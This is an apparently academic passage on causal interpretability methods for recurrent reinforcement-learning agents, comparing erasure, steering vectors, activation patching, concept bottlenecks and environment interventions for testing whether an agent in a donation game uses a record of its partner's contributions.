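Erasure is harder to interpret in a recurrent policy because the agent keeps observing its partner and writing to memory. Suppose an experimenter sets Agent B's four entries to 0.5 once, just before the agent chooses. Each new action by the partner then replaces one of the neutral values.

| Rounds since erasure | Partner always contributes | Partner never contributes |
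|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

B's response is back to normal after four rounds, so an average over a long episode would show almost no effect. Erasing the record in every round keeps B's probability of contributing at 0.50, provided the edit comes after the network has stored the newest action. If the edit comes just before that, B still reacts to the newest action and contributes with probability 0.62 or 0.38 in every round.

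The result also depends on whether the edited state carries forward. An experimenter can remove the record only from the copy of h that goes to the output and let the recurrent update receive the original. This tests the direct route from the record to the action, but it would miss an agent that uses the record to update a separate unit, perhaps one that tracks general trust, and bases its choices on that unit. To detect this indirect use, the experimenter has to pass the edited state into the next round.

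Repeated erasure needs a new eraser for each step, because an edit at one step changes the hidden states that follow. *LEACE* handles the same problem across the layers of a language model with a procedure called concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations into the next layer and fits another eraser there. Removing part of speech this way raised the prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on part of speech. For a recurrent agent, the procedure would run across the rounds of an episode instead of across layers.

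How long a single erasure lasts depends on how quickly the agent can gather the information again. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) started a navigation agent with the hidden state it had after learning its way around. The agent then typically settled on its route in about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising the parts of that state that ranked highest in a correlation analysis removed this advantage, while the uncorrelated parts did not matter. The edit had a lasting effect because the agent needed hundreds of steps to replace the lost information, compared with four rounds for Agent B.

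A variable can also return without any new observation if the network recomputes it from other activity. When *Amnesic Probing* removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes in later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found this effect in language models that apply the same layers several times, much as a recurrent policy repeatedly applies f. In one such model, Ouro, deleting a single concept's direction during the second loop left all 42 test answers intact because later loops restored it. Deleting ten directions in that loop left only 6 answers intact. Deleting ten directions for randomly chosen words left at least 87 per cent of answers unchanged in every model tested.

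Backup copies can produce the same false negative in a social policy. If an agent stores z and m separately, its log-odds of contributing might be −2 + 4 max(z, m). In ordinary play z and m are equal, so setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing. Setting both to 0 makes the probability of contributing 0.12 for every partner. Before concluding that a policy ignores a variable, an experimenter should therefore use a new probe to look for other copies, remove those too, and compare erasing the variable in one round with erasing it in every round.

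### Shared activity in a chaser and an explorer

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, removed activity from interacting agents trained with rewards. They first found patterns of brain activity shared by pairs of interacting mice, then looked for similar patterns in pairs of artificial agents. In each artificial pair, a chaser and an explorer moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, each seeing a 7-by-7 area. Both earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and the chaser also earned them for colliding with the explorer and keeping it in view. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, and the researchers trained ten pairs from different starting weights.

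Classifiers could decode collisions and the partner's approaches or escapes from these agents' activity. They could not decode these events from the activity of agents trained without social rewards, but that comparison is weak because those agents received no information about their partner's location.

To find shared activity, Zhang and colleagues calculated the covariance between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives pairs of directions, one in each network, ordered by how strongly activity along them varies together. The researchers put the chaser's top ten directions into a matrix P and computed its action scores from

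h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

The researchers ran each edited chaser with its explorer for 100 new episodes of 100 steps. Compared with the original pairs, the chasers collided with their partners less often, kept them in view for less of the time and stayed further away. All three differences were significant. As a control, they removed 25 random components that did not overlap with the shared ones and accounted for about the same variance. Removing these did not significantly reduce the social behaviour.

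The experiment is good evidence that the chaser's pursuit depends on activity in those ten directions. The control removes the same amount of activity, not just the same number of directions, and the researchers ran the agents live instead of reanalysing old recordings. But the control could be stronger. The researchers made its random components by shifting each unit's activity in time, which destroys the coordination between units. Removing equally strong, naturally coordinated activity that the agents did not share would be a better test of whether sharing is what matters.

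It is also unclear what information the ten directions contain. Zhang and colleagues chose them because they covaried with the partner's network, not because they encoded a particular fact about the partner. A chaser that follows an explorer ends up in the same part of the grid, so the shared directions could include the chaser's own position. Removing them might then make the chaser worse at navigating in general, and measures of collisions, viewing time and distance would not reveal this. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes the result as direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The experiment removed the activity altogether, so it cannot separate the effect of synchrony from the effect of the information the activity carried.

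None of this bears directly on reciprocity. A chaser is rewarded for following the explorer regardless of what the explorer did earlier, and its current observation includes the explorer's location whenever the explorer is in view. An agent could therefore pursue its partner perfectly with no record of how that partner had treated it. To test for reciprocity, the experimenters would have needed to measure whether removing the shared activity weakened the link between the partner's past behaviour and the agent's response.

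Zhang and colleagues did study a game in which this would have been possible. In the Coins task, a red agent and a blue agent each gain 1 point for picking up any coin, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers found shared activity in these agents too, but they describe the removal experiment only for the chaser. In Coins, the experiment would erase an agent's record of how often its partner had taken its coins, then check whether the agent still treated partners that took its coins differently from partners that left them alone.

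## Rewriting the variable: steering and activation patching

Erasing an agent's record of its partner can show that the agent's behaviour depends on that record. Replacing the record with a different value is a sharper test because experimenters can predict which way the behaviour should change. A reciprocating agent should contribute more if the new record describes a generous partner, and less if it describes a stingy one. Experimenters rewrite the record either by steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, or by activation patching, which copies in all or part of a hidden state from another episode.

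### Adding a vector to the hidden state

To steer an agent, an experimenter trains a linear probe for z, multiplies its weights w by a number α and adds the result to the hidden state just before the agent chooses:

h′ = h + αw

This raises the probe's prediction by α(w · w). In Agent B, the probe's four weights of 0.25 make w · w equal to 0.25, so an α of 4 raises the prediction by 1. The edit adds 1 to each record entry, which turns an empty record into a full one. B's probability of contributing then rises from 0.12 to 0.88. The edit changes Agent A's entries in the same way, but A still contributes 82 per cent of the time.

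A fixed α can overshoot. If the partner has contributed twice, an α of 4 turns the record 1, 1, 0, 0 into 2, 2, 1, 1. That amounts to six contributions in four rounds, and B contributes 98 per cent of the time. An adaptive version sets the size of the edit separately for each state:

h′ = h + (z* − ẑ) w / (w · w)

Here z* is the target value and ẑ is the probe's current prediction. This is the smallest edit that moves the prediction to the target. With a target of 1, the edit adds 0.5 to each entry of the record 1, 1, 0, 0. B then contributes 88 per cent of the time, the same rate as with a full record.

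The probe's weights can still be the wrong direction to add. The round-counting agent's log-odds of contributing are −1 + 2c, where c changes from 0 to 1 halfway through the episode. If one unit holds c and another holds z + c, the best probe for z subtracts the first unit from the second. Steering from z = 0 to z = 1 along the probe's weights then adds 0.5 to the second unit and subtracts 0.5 from the first. In the first half of the episode, this lowers the agent's probability of contributing from 0.27 to 0.12. The agent doesn't use z, so the fall comes entirely from the damage to its round counter.

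*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the plain probe direction ignores how the layers that produce the action will respond to the edit, so it also computes a direction that takes those layers into account. In the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT, the study found a linear steering direction for each of seven quantities, including four distances that depend non-linearly on the positions of objects. Finding a direction that changes behaviour is weaker evidence that the policy uses the variable than it may seem, because an experimenter who searches for an effect will often find one.

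### Copying a state from a donor episode

Activation patching uses values that the network itself produced. The experimenter runs a recipient episode in which the partner has given nothing and saves the hidden state h_r just before the agent chooses. A donor episode, in which the partner has always contributed, supplies the state h_d at the same point. The experimenter then replaces h_r with h_d, or replaces only one subspace of it:

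h′ = h_r + P(h_d − h_r)

The matrix P projects onto the chosen subspace. If the subspace is a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the formula becomes h′ = h_r + [v · (h_d − h_r)]v. The network then computes its action probabilities from h′. A convenient score is how far they move towards the donor's:

shift = [π(contribute | h′) − π(contribute | h_r)] / [π(contribute | h_d) − π(contribute | h_r)]

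A shift of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the recipient now acts as the donor would. The score is undefined when donor and recipient already behave alike, as they do in Agent A, so experimenters should also report the raw probabilities.

The table shows what happens when the experimenter copies the four record entries into a recipient with an empty record.

| Patch | Agent A | Agents B and C |
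|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Full record, copied after the latest observation | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Full record, copied before the latest observation | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Empty record from another episode | 0.82 | 0.12 |

In the second row, B and C move from 0.12 to 0.88, a shift of 1, while A stays at 0.82. Patching therefore separates A from B and C but, like erasure, cannot separate B from C.

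Replacing the whole hidden state would give the same numbers but prove much less. The policy computes its action from h alone, so with the donor's h it must produce the donor's action probabilities, whatever they depend on. The round-counting agent would also change its behaviour if the donor state came from later in the episode. A good donor therefore has the same round number, own past moves and current observation as the recipient, and differs only in the record.

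The agent's latest observation is the hardest thing to match, because a partner with a full record has just contributed and a partner with an empty record has not. One solution is to show the agent a blank screen before it chooses. Another is to compare records that end in the same move, such as a single recent contribution and four contributions, which give B probabilities of 0.27 and 0.88. A third is to patch the previous hidden state and let the recipient process its own latest observation. This adds the partner's newest refusal to the copied record, which explains the 0.73 in the third row.

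The last row is a control, in which the donor has the same record but a history that differs in other respects. This patch should have no effect, and if it has one, it is carrying something besides z. The experimenter should also run the patch in reverse. Copying an empty record into an episode with a generous partner should lower B's probability from 0.88 to 0.12.

The effect of a single patch disappears within four rounds, as it does with a single erasure. Patching the record in every round keeps B's probability of contributing at 0.88. Copying the whole state in every round would be pointless because the recipient would just replay the donor's choices. With a responsive partner, even one patch can alter the rest of the episode, because the agent contributes, the partner reciprocates, and the false record becomes true. This is a real effect of the edit, but scripted partners make it easier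 to isolate the agent's part in it.

### Editing plans in Sokoban

No published study appears to have rewritten a partner's contribution record in a recurrent policy trained by reward. Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen agents would suit a similar test. An experimenter could copy in the hidden state from an episode with a partner who served quickly and check whether the agent gave its current partner the serving job. Apart from Allchin's edits to agents that steer hidden automata, the best evidence comes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

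In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times before every move. They then trained linear probes for features of the network's plan, such as the direction in which the agent would next leave a given square and the direction in which a box would next leave it.

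They used an adaptive edit like the one above. It raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level and set the scores for the other directions to zero. They searched for the best level for each probe, because weak edits had no effect and strong ones could make the agent act at random. The table lists each probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, and the percentage of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

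| Decoded variable | Probe's F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

Only the box-direction probe had a strong causal effect. The next-box probe was slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, but edits with the next-box probe worked less often.

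Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits tended to fail when they would push a box into an obvious dead end. For the best-case column, they therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a dead end. Three independent attempts with a 7.1 per cent chance each would succeed at least once in about 20 per cent of cases, so most of the increase to 20.7 per cent could come from having three tries. For box directions, the same calculation gives 87 per cent, slightly above the measured 82.5 per cent.

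An edit can fail even when the network uses the variable. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the activations for the square where the agent, box or target currently was, so the activations for other squares still encoded the original plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. If a network records a partner's behaviour in several linked places, editing only one of them might fail in the same way.

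In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another network with the same design and had much more success with the agent's direction. For each square, their probes decoded the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Probes on the network's memory far outperformed probes on the raw board, so the information was not simply visible in the puzzle.

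The researchers built two types of level, with 200 of each made by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs. In the first type, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. In the second, it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without these edits, the agent chose the short option. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had turned onto it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from randomly initialised probes. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over five probes of each kind.

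| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. Any disturbance to the memory of the short route may be enough to make the agent abandon it. The results for the agent's path also varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a single random vector would have been a poor control. The trained probes still did better on average in every comparison, and the margin was large except for boxes in the first layer, where it was fairly small.

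Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan after the edits and showed examples in which it had switched to the long route. The decoded plan was almost guaranteed to change at the edited squares, because the vectors used for the edits came from the same probes that decoded the plan. Changes at unedited squares are the informative ones, because they would mean the network had built a new plan around the false information.

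Taufeeque and colleagues report a success rate of 7.1 per cent for edits to the agent's direction, while Bush and colleagues report at least 90 per cent. Several differences between the experiments could explain this apparent disagreement. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time on difficult levels, where the new direction could easily ruin a good plan. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole route, and their long route still solved the puzzle. Their network was also trained separately, and they defined direction slightly differently. A low success rate may therefore mean that the edit was incomplete or the alternative was unattractive, and a high one may depend on levels designed to make the switch easy.

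Neither network has a partner. The edited variable is the agent's own plan, which is closer to its next action than a record of another agent's past actions would be. Nothing on the board contradicts a false plan, as a partner's next move can with a false record.

### Choosing where to edit

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where an edit works. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used a probe's weights to steer the language model Llama-3.3-70B, and chose layer 48 because probes performed best there on held-out data. Two studies of networks trained on known answers show how choosing a layer this way can fail.

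*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* studies image networks that count black shapes on a grid. The researchers paired an image of two objects with a copy in which they had deleted one, then moved activations between the runs on the two images. In the middle layers, patching the activations of the object present in both images changed the answer, even though probes performed poorly on them. These activations must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image. The network produces its answer from a separate summary position. By the middle layers, a probe could decode the count there with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching that position changed the answer only in the final layers. Patching it only at the first layer where a probe was accurate would have missed this later influence.

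In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. To choose a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the decoded depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the second layer's attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

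The researchers then used patching to locate the step at which the network retrieved the bracket. They corrupted an input and restored activations from the intact run, one stage at a time. Restoring activations before the second layer's attention step recovered almost none of the correct answers, while restoring them after it recovered all of them.

Sharma and colleagues also edited the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, and found that the depth and distance directions help direct its attention. The variables may therefore influence the answer through a route that the first ablation did not disrupt, so "decodable but unused" would be too simple a description.

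### Policies with named concepts

An experimenter can avoid searching for a variable by building it into the policy. A concept bottleneck policy first estimates a set of named facts, such as a teammate's position, and then chooses its action from those estimates alone. The training objective has two parts:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective, L_C penalises errors in the estimated facts, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, the experimenter can overwrite one estimate and measure how much reward the agents lose.

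*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Niko Grupen's doctoral thesis, applied this method to several multi-agent games. In a cooking game, it overwrote everything each agent had estimated about its teammate. One pair had learned to divide the work, with one agent bringing tomatoes to the pot and the other delivering soup, and its reward collapsed. Another pair had learned to work separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and it lost no reward. Both pairs had accurate estimates, but only the first depended on them.

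Overwriting one estimate at a time showed that the cooperating agents relied mainly on which way their teammate was facing. When Grupen removed that estimate from the bottleneck and trained new agents, the new agents relied on whether their teammate was holding soup. An agent may therefore ignore a social variable only because another one serves the same purpose, and a different training run could reverse the result.

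The thesis also studied Clean Up, a social dilemma in which agents earn rewards by collecting apples. Apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, but cleaning takes time away from collecting, so every agent benefits when another one cleans. Grupen overwrote each estimate of each agent in turn, recorded the average reward of all the agents, and then used a sparse regression to link interventions that had similar outcomes.

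The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 fell together under some of the interventions, which at first suggested that the two were coordinating. The regression showed no link between their estimates of each other, but it showed a strong link between two of Agent 1's other estimates, the location of the nearest pollution and the direction Agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 regularly left the apple patch to clean the river, and apples then grew in the area it had left. Agent 1 used both estimates to judge when to go there and eat them. When Grupen overwrote either one, Agent 1 went the wrong way and collided with Agent 2, which lowered both agents' rewards.

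This comes closer to the running example than the Sokoban studies do, because the game is a social dilemma and the edited variable describes another agent. But it is evidence of free-riding rather than reciprocity, because Agent 1 responds to Agent 4's public service by taking the apples. Agent 1 also uses Agent 4's current orientation, not a record of past cleaning, and the thesis left policies with memory to future work. The link in the regression shows only that two edits had similar results, so the explanation for the similarity depends partly on watching the agents play.

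In the donation game, a bottleneck could contain a unit for z, and an experimenter could measure the reciprocity slope by setting that unit to 0 and then to 1. This would show whether the policy had learned to reciprocate, but not whether it would have learned to store z from reward alone, because the unit would have been trained on labels for z.

The more recent *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds memory. Its cooperative agents summarise their history in a recurrent state, convert that state into 8, 16 or 24 concepts, and estimate the value of each action from these concepts. The researchers don't name the concepts in advance, but work out what each stands for from how strongly it affects the reconstruction of different parts of the observation. They use attention weights to measure how much one agent depends on another.

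In one simulated battle, an agent's dependence on a distant teammate, measured by an attention weight, rose to 0.541, where an even split between two teammates would be 0.5. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agent was coordinating with that teammate, who was chasing the main target. However, the network computes this weight during normal operation, so it does not show what the agent would have done with different information about the teammate. Overwriting a discovered concept would be a better test, but the experimenter would first have to be confident of what the concept means.

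### Patches that open a new pathway

Patching a single direction can make an agent respond to a variable that it normally ignores. A hypothetical Agent D has log-odds of contributing of −2 + 8u, where u is a unit that stays at 0 throughout ordinary play. A second unit, s, stores the partner's record but affects nothing else in the network. D therefore contributes 12 per cent of the time with every partner.

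Now suppose the experimenter patches a direction that gives equal weight to s and u. In the recipient, both units are 0. In the donor, s is 1 and u is 0. Patching splits this difference equally between the two units, so each becomes 0.5. D's log-odds rise from −2 to 2, and it contributes 88 per cent of the time. A probe along this direction also decodes z perfectly. Both results suggest that Agent D is a reciprocator, although it has never treated two partners differently.

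Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The illusory direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies with z but cannot affect the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but does not vary with z. They argue that the illusion is likely to occur in real language models, especially in the hidden units of a layer whose output weights map many directions to zero.

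The main example in "Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" is GPT-2 completing sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, so that the model has to supply the other. The paper uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a desired way. DAS found a direction that seemed to store the order of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes very little to the task. The paper also reports a direction in the model's main information channel that passed further tests, so it does not conclude that all subspace patching is unreliable.

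Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". In their view, such patches reveal facts about how a network distributes information across its units. The test for an illusion removes the part of a direction that does not influence the next layer, patches along the rest and checks whether most of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues also argue that this test can reject the correct direction.

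Wu and colleagues take their counterexample from Makelov and colleagues' small network. The network copies its input into its first and third hidden units, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the signal reaches the output only through the third unit. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part that the output layer cannot read, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original change. The test would therefore reject the direction that everyone agrees is correct.

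This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to a length of 1, and they say that this would make the loss even larger. In this network, rescaling instead restores the full change to 5. But it also restores the full effect of the suspect direction, which mixes the first and second units. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction does. The test fails to pick out the suspect direction either way, so the criticism holds for this example even though the calculation behind it needs correcting.

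Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments on real models. Patching the suspect layer changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, whereas their own patches to the main channel succeeded in about 70 per cent. Makelov and colleagues also measured the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which can shrink a lot without changing the prediction. This objection matters less for a policy that samples its actions, because any change in probability changes its behaviour. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

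When testing whether an agent reciprocates, a suitable comparison matters more than the name of the phenomenon. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of patching each subspace with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. In Agent D, patching the equal mix of s and u raises the log-odds by 4 and patching the perpendicular direction lowers them by 4, so patching the whole state has no effect. If patching one part has a larger effect than patching the whole, the rest of the state must have an opposing effect.

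Patching a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) can change a model's output more than replacing the entire input does. This occurred in many language models, and most cases came from the way DAS chooses its direction. A common version of DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect on the output, so training favours directions that overshoot. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input brought the results close to that effect.

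The same comparison takes no extra work in a recurrent policy. With a matched donor, copying the whole hidden state gives exactly the donor's action probabilities. Patching the record alone should not normally move the agent further than that, and a shift well above 1 suggests that the patch has opened a new pathway. In Agent D, the donor and the recipient both contribute 12 per cent of the time, so any effect of the patch is suspect.

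### States that never occur in play

Even without a dormant pathway, an edit can create a hidden state that the network would never otherwise produce, and the policy's response to that state may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that edited states often differ from natural ones across a wide range of methods. Some of these differences are harmless because the rest of the network does not react to them. Others are "pernicious" (the paper's term) because they can activate mechanisms that the network does not normally use.

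Some unnaturalness is unavoidable because the experiment is meant to give an agent a false record, which an agent with perfect memory would never have. But the hidden state can still be realistic. In the donation game, a full record is a normal state even if the current partner has not earned it, whereas a record of 2, 2, 1, 1 is not a normal state.

Grupen's thesis on concept bottlenecks tested this by overwriting the agents' estimates of their teammates' orientations, using values both inside and outside the range that occurred during play. The conclusions were the same. For the robot policy, the researchers limited their edits to 4 per cent of the length of the hidden representation. This keeps the edited states close to the originals, but the edits may be too small to turn one remembered history into another.

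The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates a check for language models that score answers. It records normal activations, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far an edited activation a lies from them:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

By default, it flags distances above 2. It then labels a flagged edit harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and pernicious otherwise.

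Both rules would be unreliable for a recurrent policy. If the hidden state has 128 numbers, D² averages 128 across natural states, so their typical distance is about 11 and a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. The experimenter should set the threshold using natural states that were not used to calculate μ and Σ. Effect size is also a poor guide to whether an effect is genuine, because a policy that uses the record should respond strongly to a change in it.

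Distance from the average can also fail to detect impossible states. If partners flip fair coins, every real record in Agent B has a D of 2. The record 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 can never occur, but it has a D of 0 because it is the average. Comparing an edited state with its nearest recorded neighbour would detect the impossible record, which is a distance of 1 from every real one. A full record copied from a donor matches a real one exactly.

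## Changing the partner's past in the environment

Patching shows that Agents B and C both use the record entries, but it doesn't show what the entries represent. The label "the partner's contributions" comes from a probe, and that probe fits C's record of units received equally well. The meaning of a stored value depends on which events normally change it, so an experimenter can identify that meaning by changing the events and leaving the network alone.

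Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested two recurrent agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. One agent had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, matched the side with the reward. The other had trained with every combination. When floor and reward matched, both agents chose the correct arm at least 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then varied the reward's location independently of the floor. The agent trained on every combination still found the reward more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other agent found it only about half the time, because it had learned to choose an arm based on the floor.

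### Three ways to edit what the partner did

The easiest edit changes only what the agent sees. The partner contributes as usual and the 3 units arrive, but the agent's observation shows that the partner gave nothing. The agent's payoff and the rest of the environment stay the same.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran a comparable test while studying saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Their agent played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and the maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it. When they repeatedly replaced the displayed score with a random number or reset it to zero, the agent earned less reward, so its play did depend on the display. But the maps looked much the same whether or not an edit harmed the agent's play, so they were a poor guide to its behaviour.

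Editing the display is easy in the donation game because each observation contains only two facts. In a game where agents move around, editing the display can produce contradictions, such as an agent colliding with a partner that is displayed somewhere else.

Another option is to script the partner's actions and let the environment run as usual. The partner actually stops contributing, and the agent's income falls as it normally would. Mon-Williams and colleagues did this when they changed the partner in the kitchen. Everything the agent sees could have happened in ordinary play, and the script ensures that the partner isn't responding to the agent. Déletang and colleagues illustrated this second advantage with two agents that step left or right together. One chooses at random, while the other tries to copy it and makes a random move 10 per cent of the time. Watching them doesn't reveal which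 one leads. When the experimenters forced the red agent left and the blue agent went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

The disadvantage of scripting the partner is that it changes too much. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the system. An edit meant to test whether an agent responds to its partner's actions is fat-hand if it also cuts the agent's income.

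The remaining option is to script the partner and restore the payoffs and resources that its actions would have produced. In the donation game, the partner stops contributing, but the experimenter gives the agent 3 units in every round. The agent then receives the same observations as if the experimenter had edited only the display, so it must make the same choices. In richer games, this edit is safer because the game renders a consistent scene.

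### The reciprocity slope

Written as the result of an environment edit, the reciprocity slope is

slope = P(contribute | do(z = 1)) − P(contribute | do(z = 0))

The notation "do" means that the experimenter sets the record instead of waiting for it to occur. The slope also depends on what happens to the agent's income. If the experimenter holds m, the record of units received, at a chosen value, the slope becomes

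slope at m = P(contribute | do(z = 1, m)) − P(contribute | do(z = 0, m))

The table gives each agent's probability of contributing after four edited rounds.

| Partner's contributions | Units received | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all four rounds | In all four rounds | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| None | None | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| None | In all four rounds | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
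| In all four rounds | None | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

B and C both have a slope of 0.76 when the world evolves freely, but they differ in the third row. When the experimenter removes the contributions but keeps the payoffs, B falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and C stays at 0.88. Removing the payoffs but keeping the contributions lowers C and leaves B unchanged. With payoffs held fixed, B's slope is still 0.76 and C's is 0.

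A proper test needs both payoff conditions, full and empty, because testing only one can be misleading. For the agent that stores both z and m, with log-odds of −2 + 4 max(z, m), the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12 only if the experimenter removes both the contributions and the payoffs. Its slope is therefore 0 when the payoffs are kept full and 0.76 when they are kept empty.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's effect on an outcome into the part that passes through all the agents' later actions and the part that passes through the state of the world. The two parts may not add up to the total effect if the experimenter measures both from the original episode, but they do if the experimenter changes one route first, then changes the other while leaving the first change in place.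 In one simulated medical case, a treatment failed but would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if a clinician had overridden an AI system's recommendation at one step. Later decisions by the clinician and the AI accounted for 45.6 per cent of this effect, and the patient's condition accounted for the other 54.4 per cent.

For the agent that stores both z and m, removing the contributions first has no effect, and then removing the payoffs lowers the probability by 0.76. In the reverse order, removing the payoffs has no effect, and removing the contributions causes the whole fall. The share of the fall attributed to each therefore depends on the order, which is a good reason to report all four combinations of keeping and removing them instead of a single percentage.

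### When a contribution changes the food supply

In the donation game, restoring the payoffs takes one extra payment per round. It is much harder in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game that Grupen's thesis used to study free-riding. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, describe how its food supply works. If w is the amount of waste in the water and w* is the level at which apples stop growing, the growth rate is proportional to

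1 − w/w*

and stays at zero above w*. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody eats until somebody cleans.

A partner's cleaning therefore affects the agent in two ways. The agent might repay it, and it also adds apples to the orchard. When the partner stops, the apples run out, which gives the agent a reason to clean other than repaying the partner. Suppose an agent's log-odds of going to clean are −1 + 2z − 2s, where z is now the partner's recent record of cleaning and s is the supply of apples, both between 0 and 1.

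| Partner | Apple supply | Probability that the agent cleans |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps cleaning | Full | 0.27 |
| Stops | Runs out | 0.27 |
| Stops | Kept full | 0.05 |
| Keeps cleaning | Kept at zero | 0.73 |

When the experimenter scripts the partner and lets the river fill with waste, the slope is 0 and the agent seems indifferent to its partner. When the experimenter also keeps the apple supply full, the slope is 0.22. The agent reciprocates in both cases, but in the first its greater need for apples exactly cancels the effect.

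To keep the apple supply full, the experimenter has to remove the waste that the partner would have removed, at the same moments. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, cleaning works only at close range, so a player has to leave the orchard to do it. If the partner stays in the orchard instead, it will eat apples and change the supply again. The simplest solution is to have the partner walk to the river as usual and stand idle there while the experimenter removes the waste.

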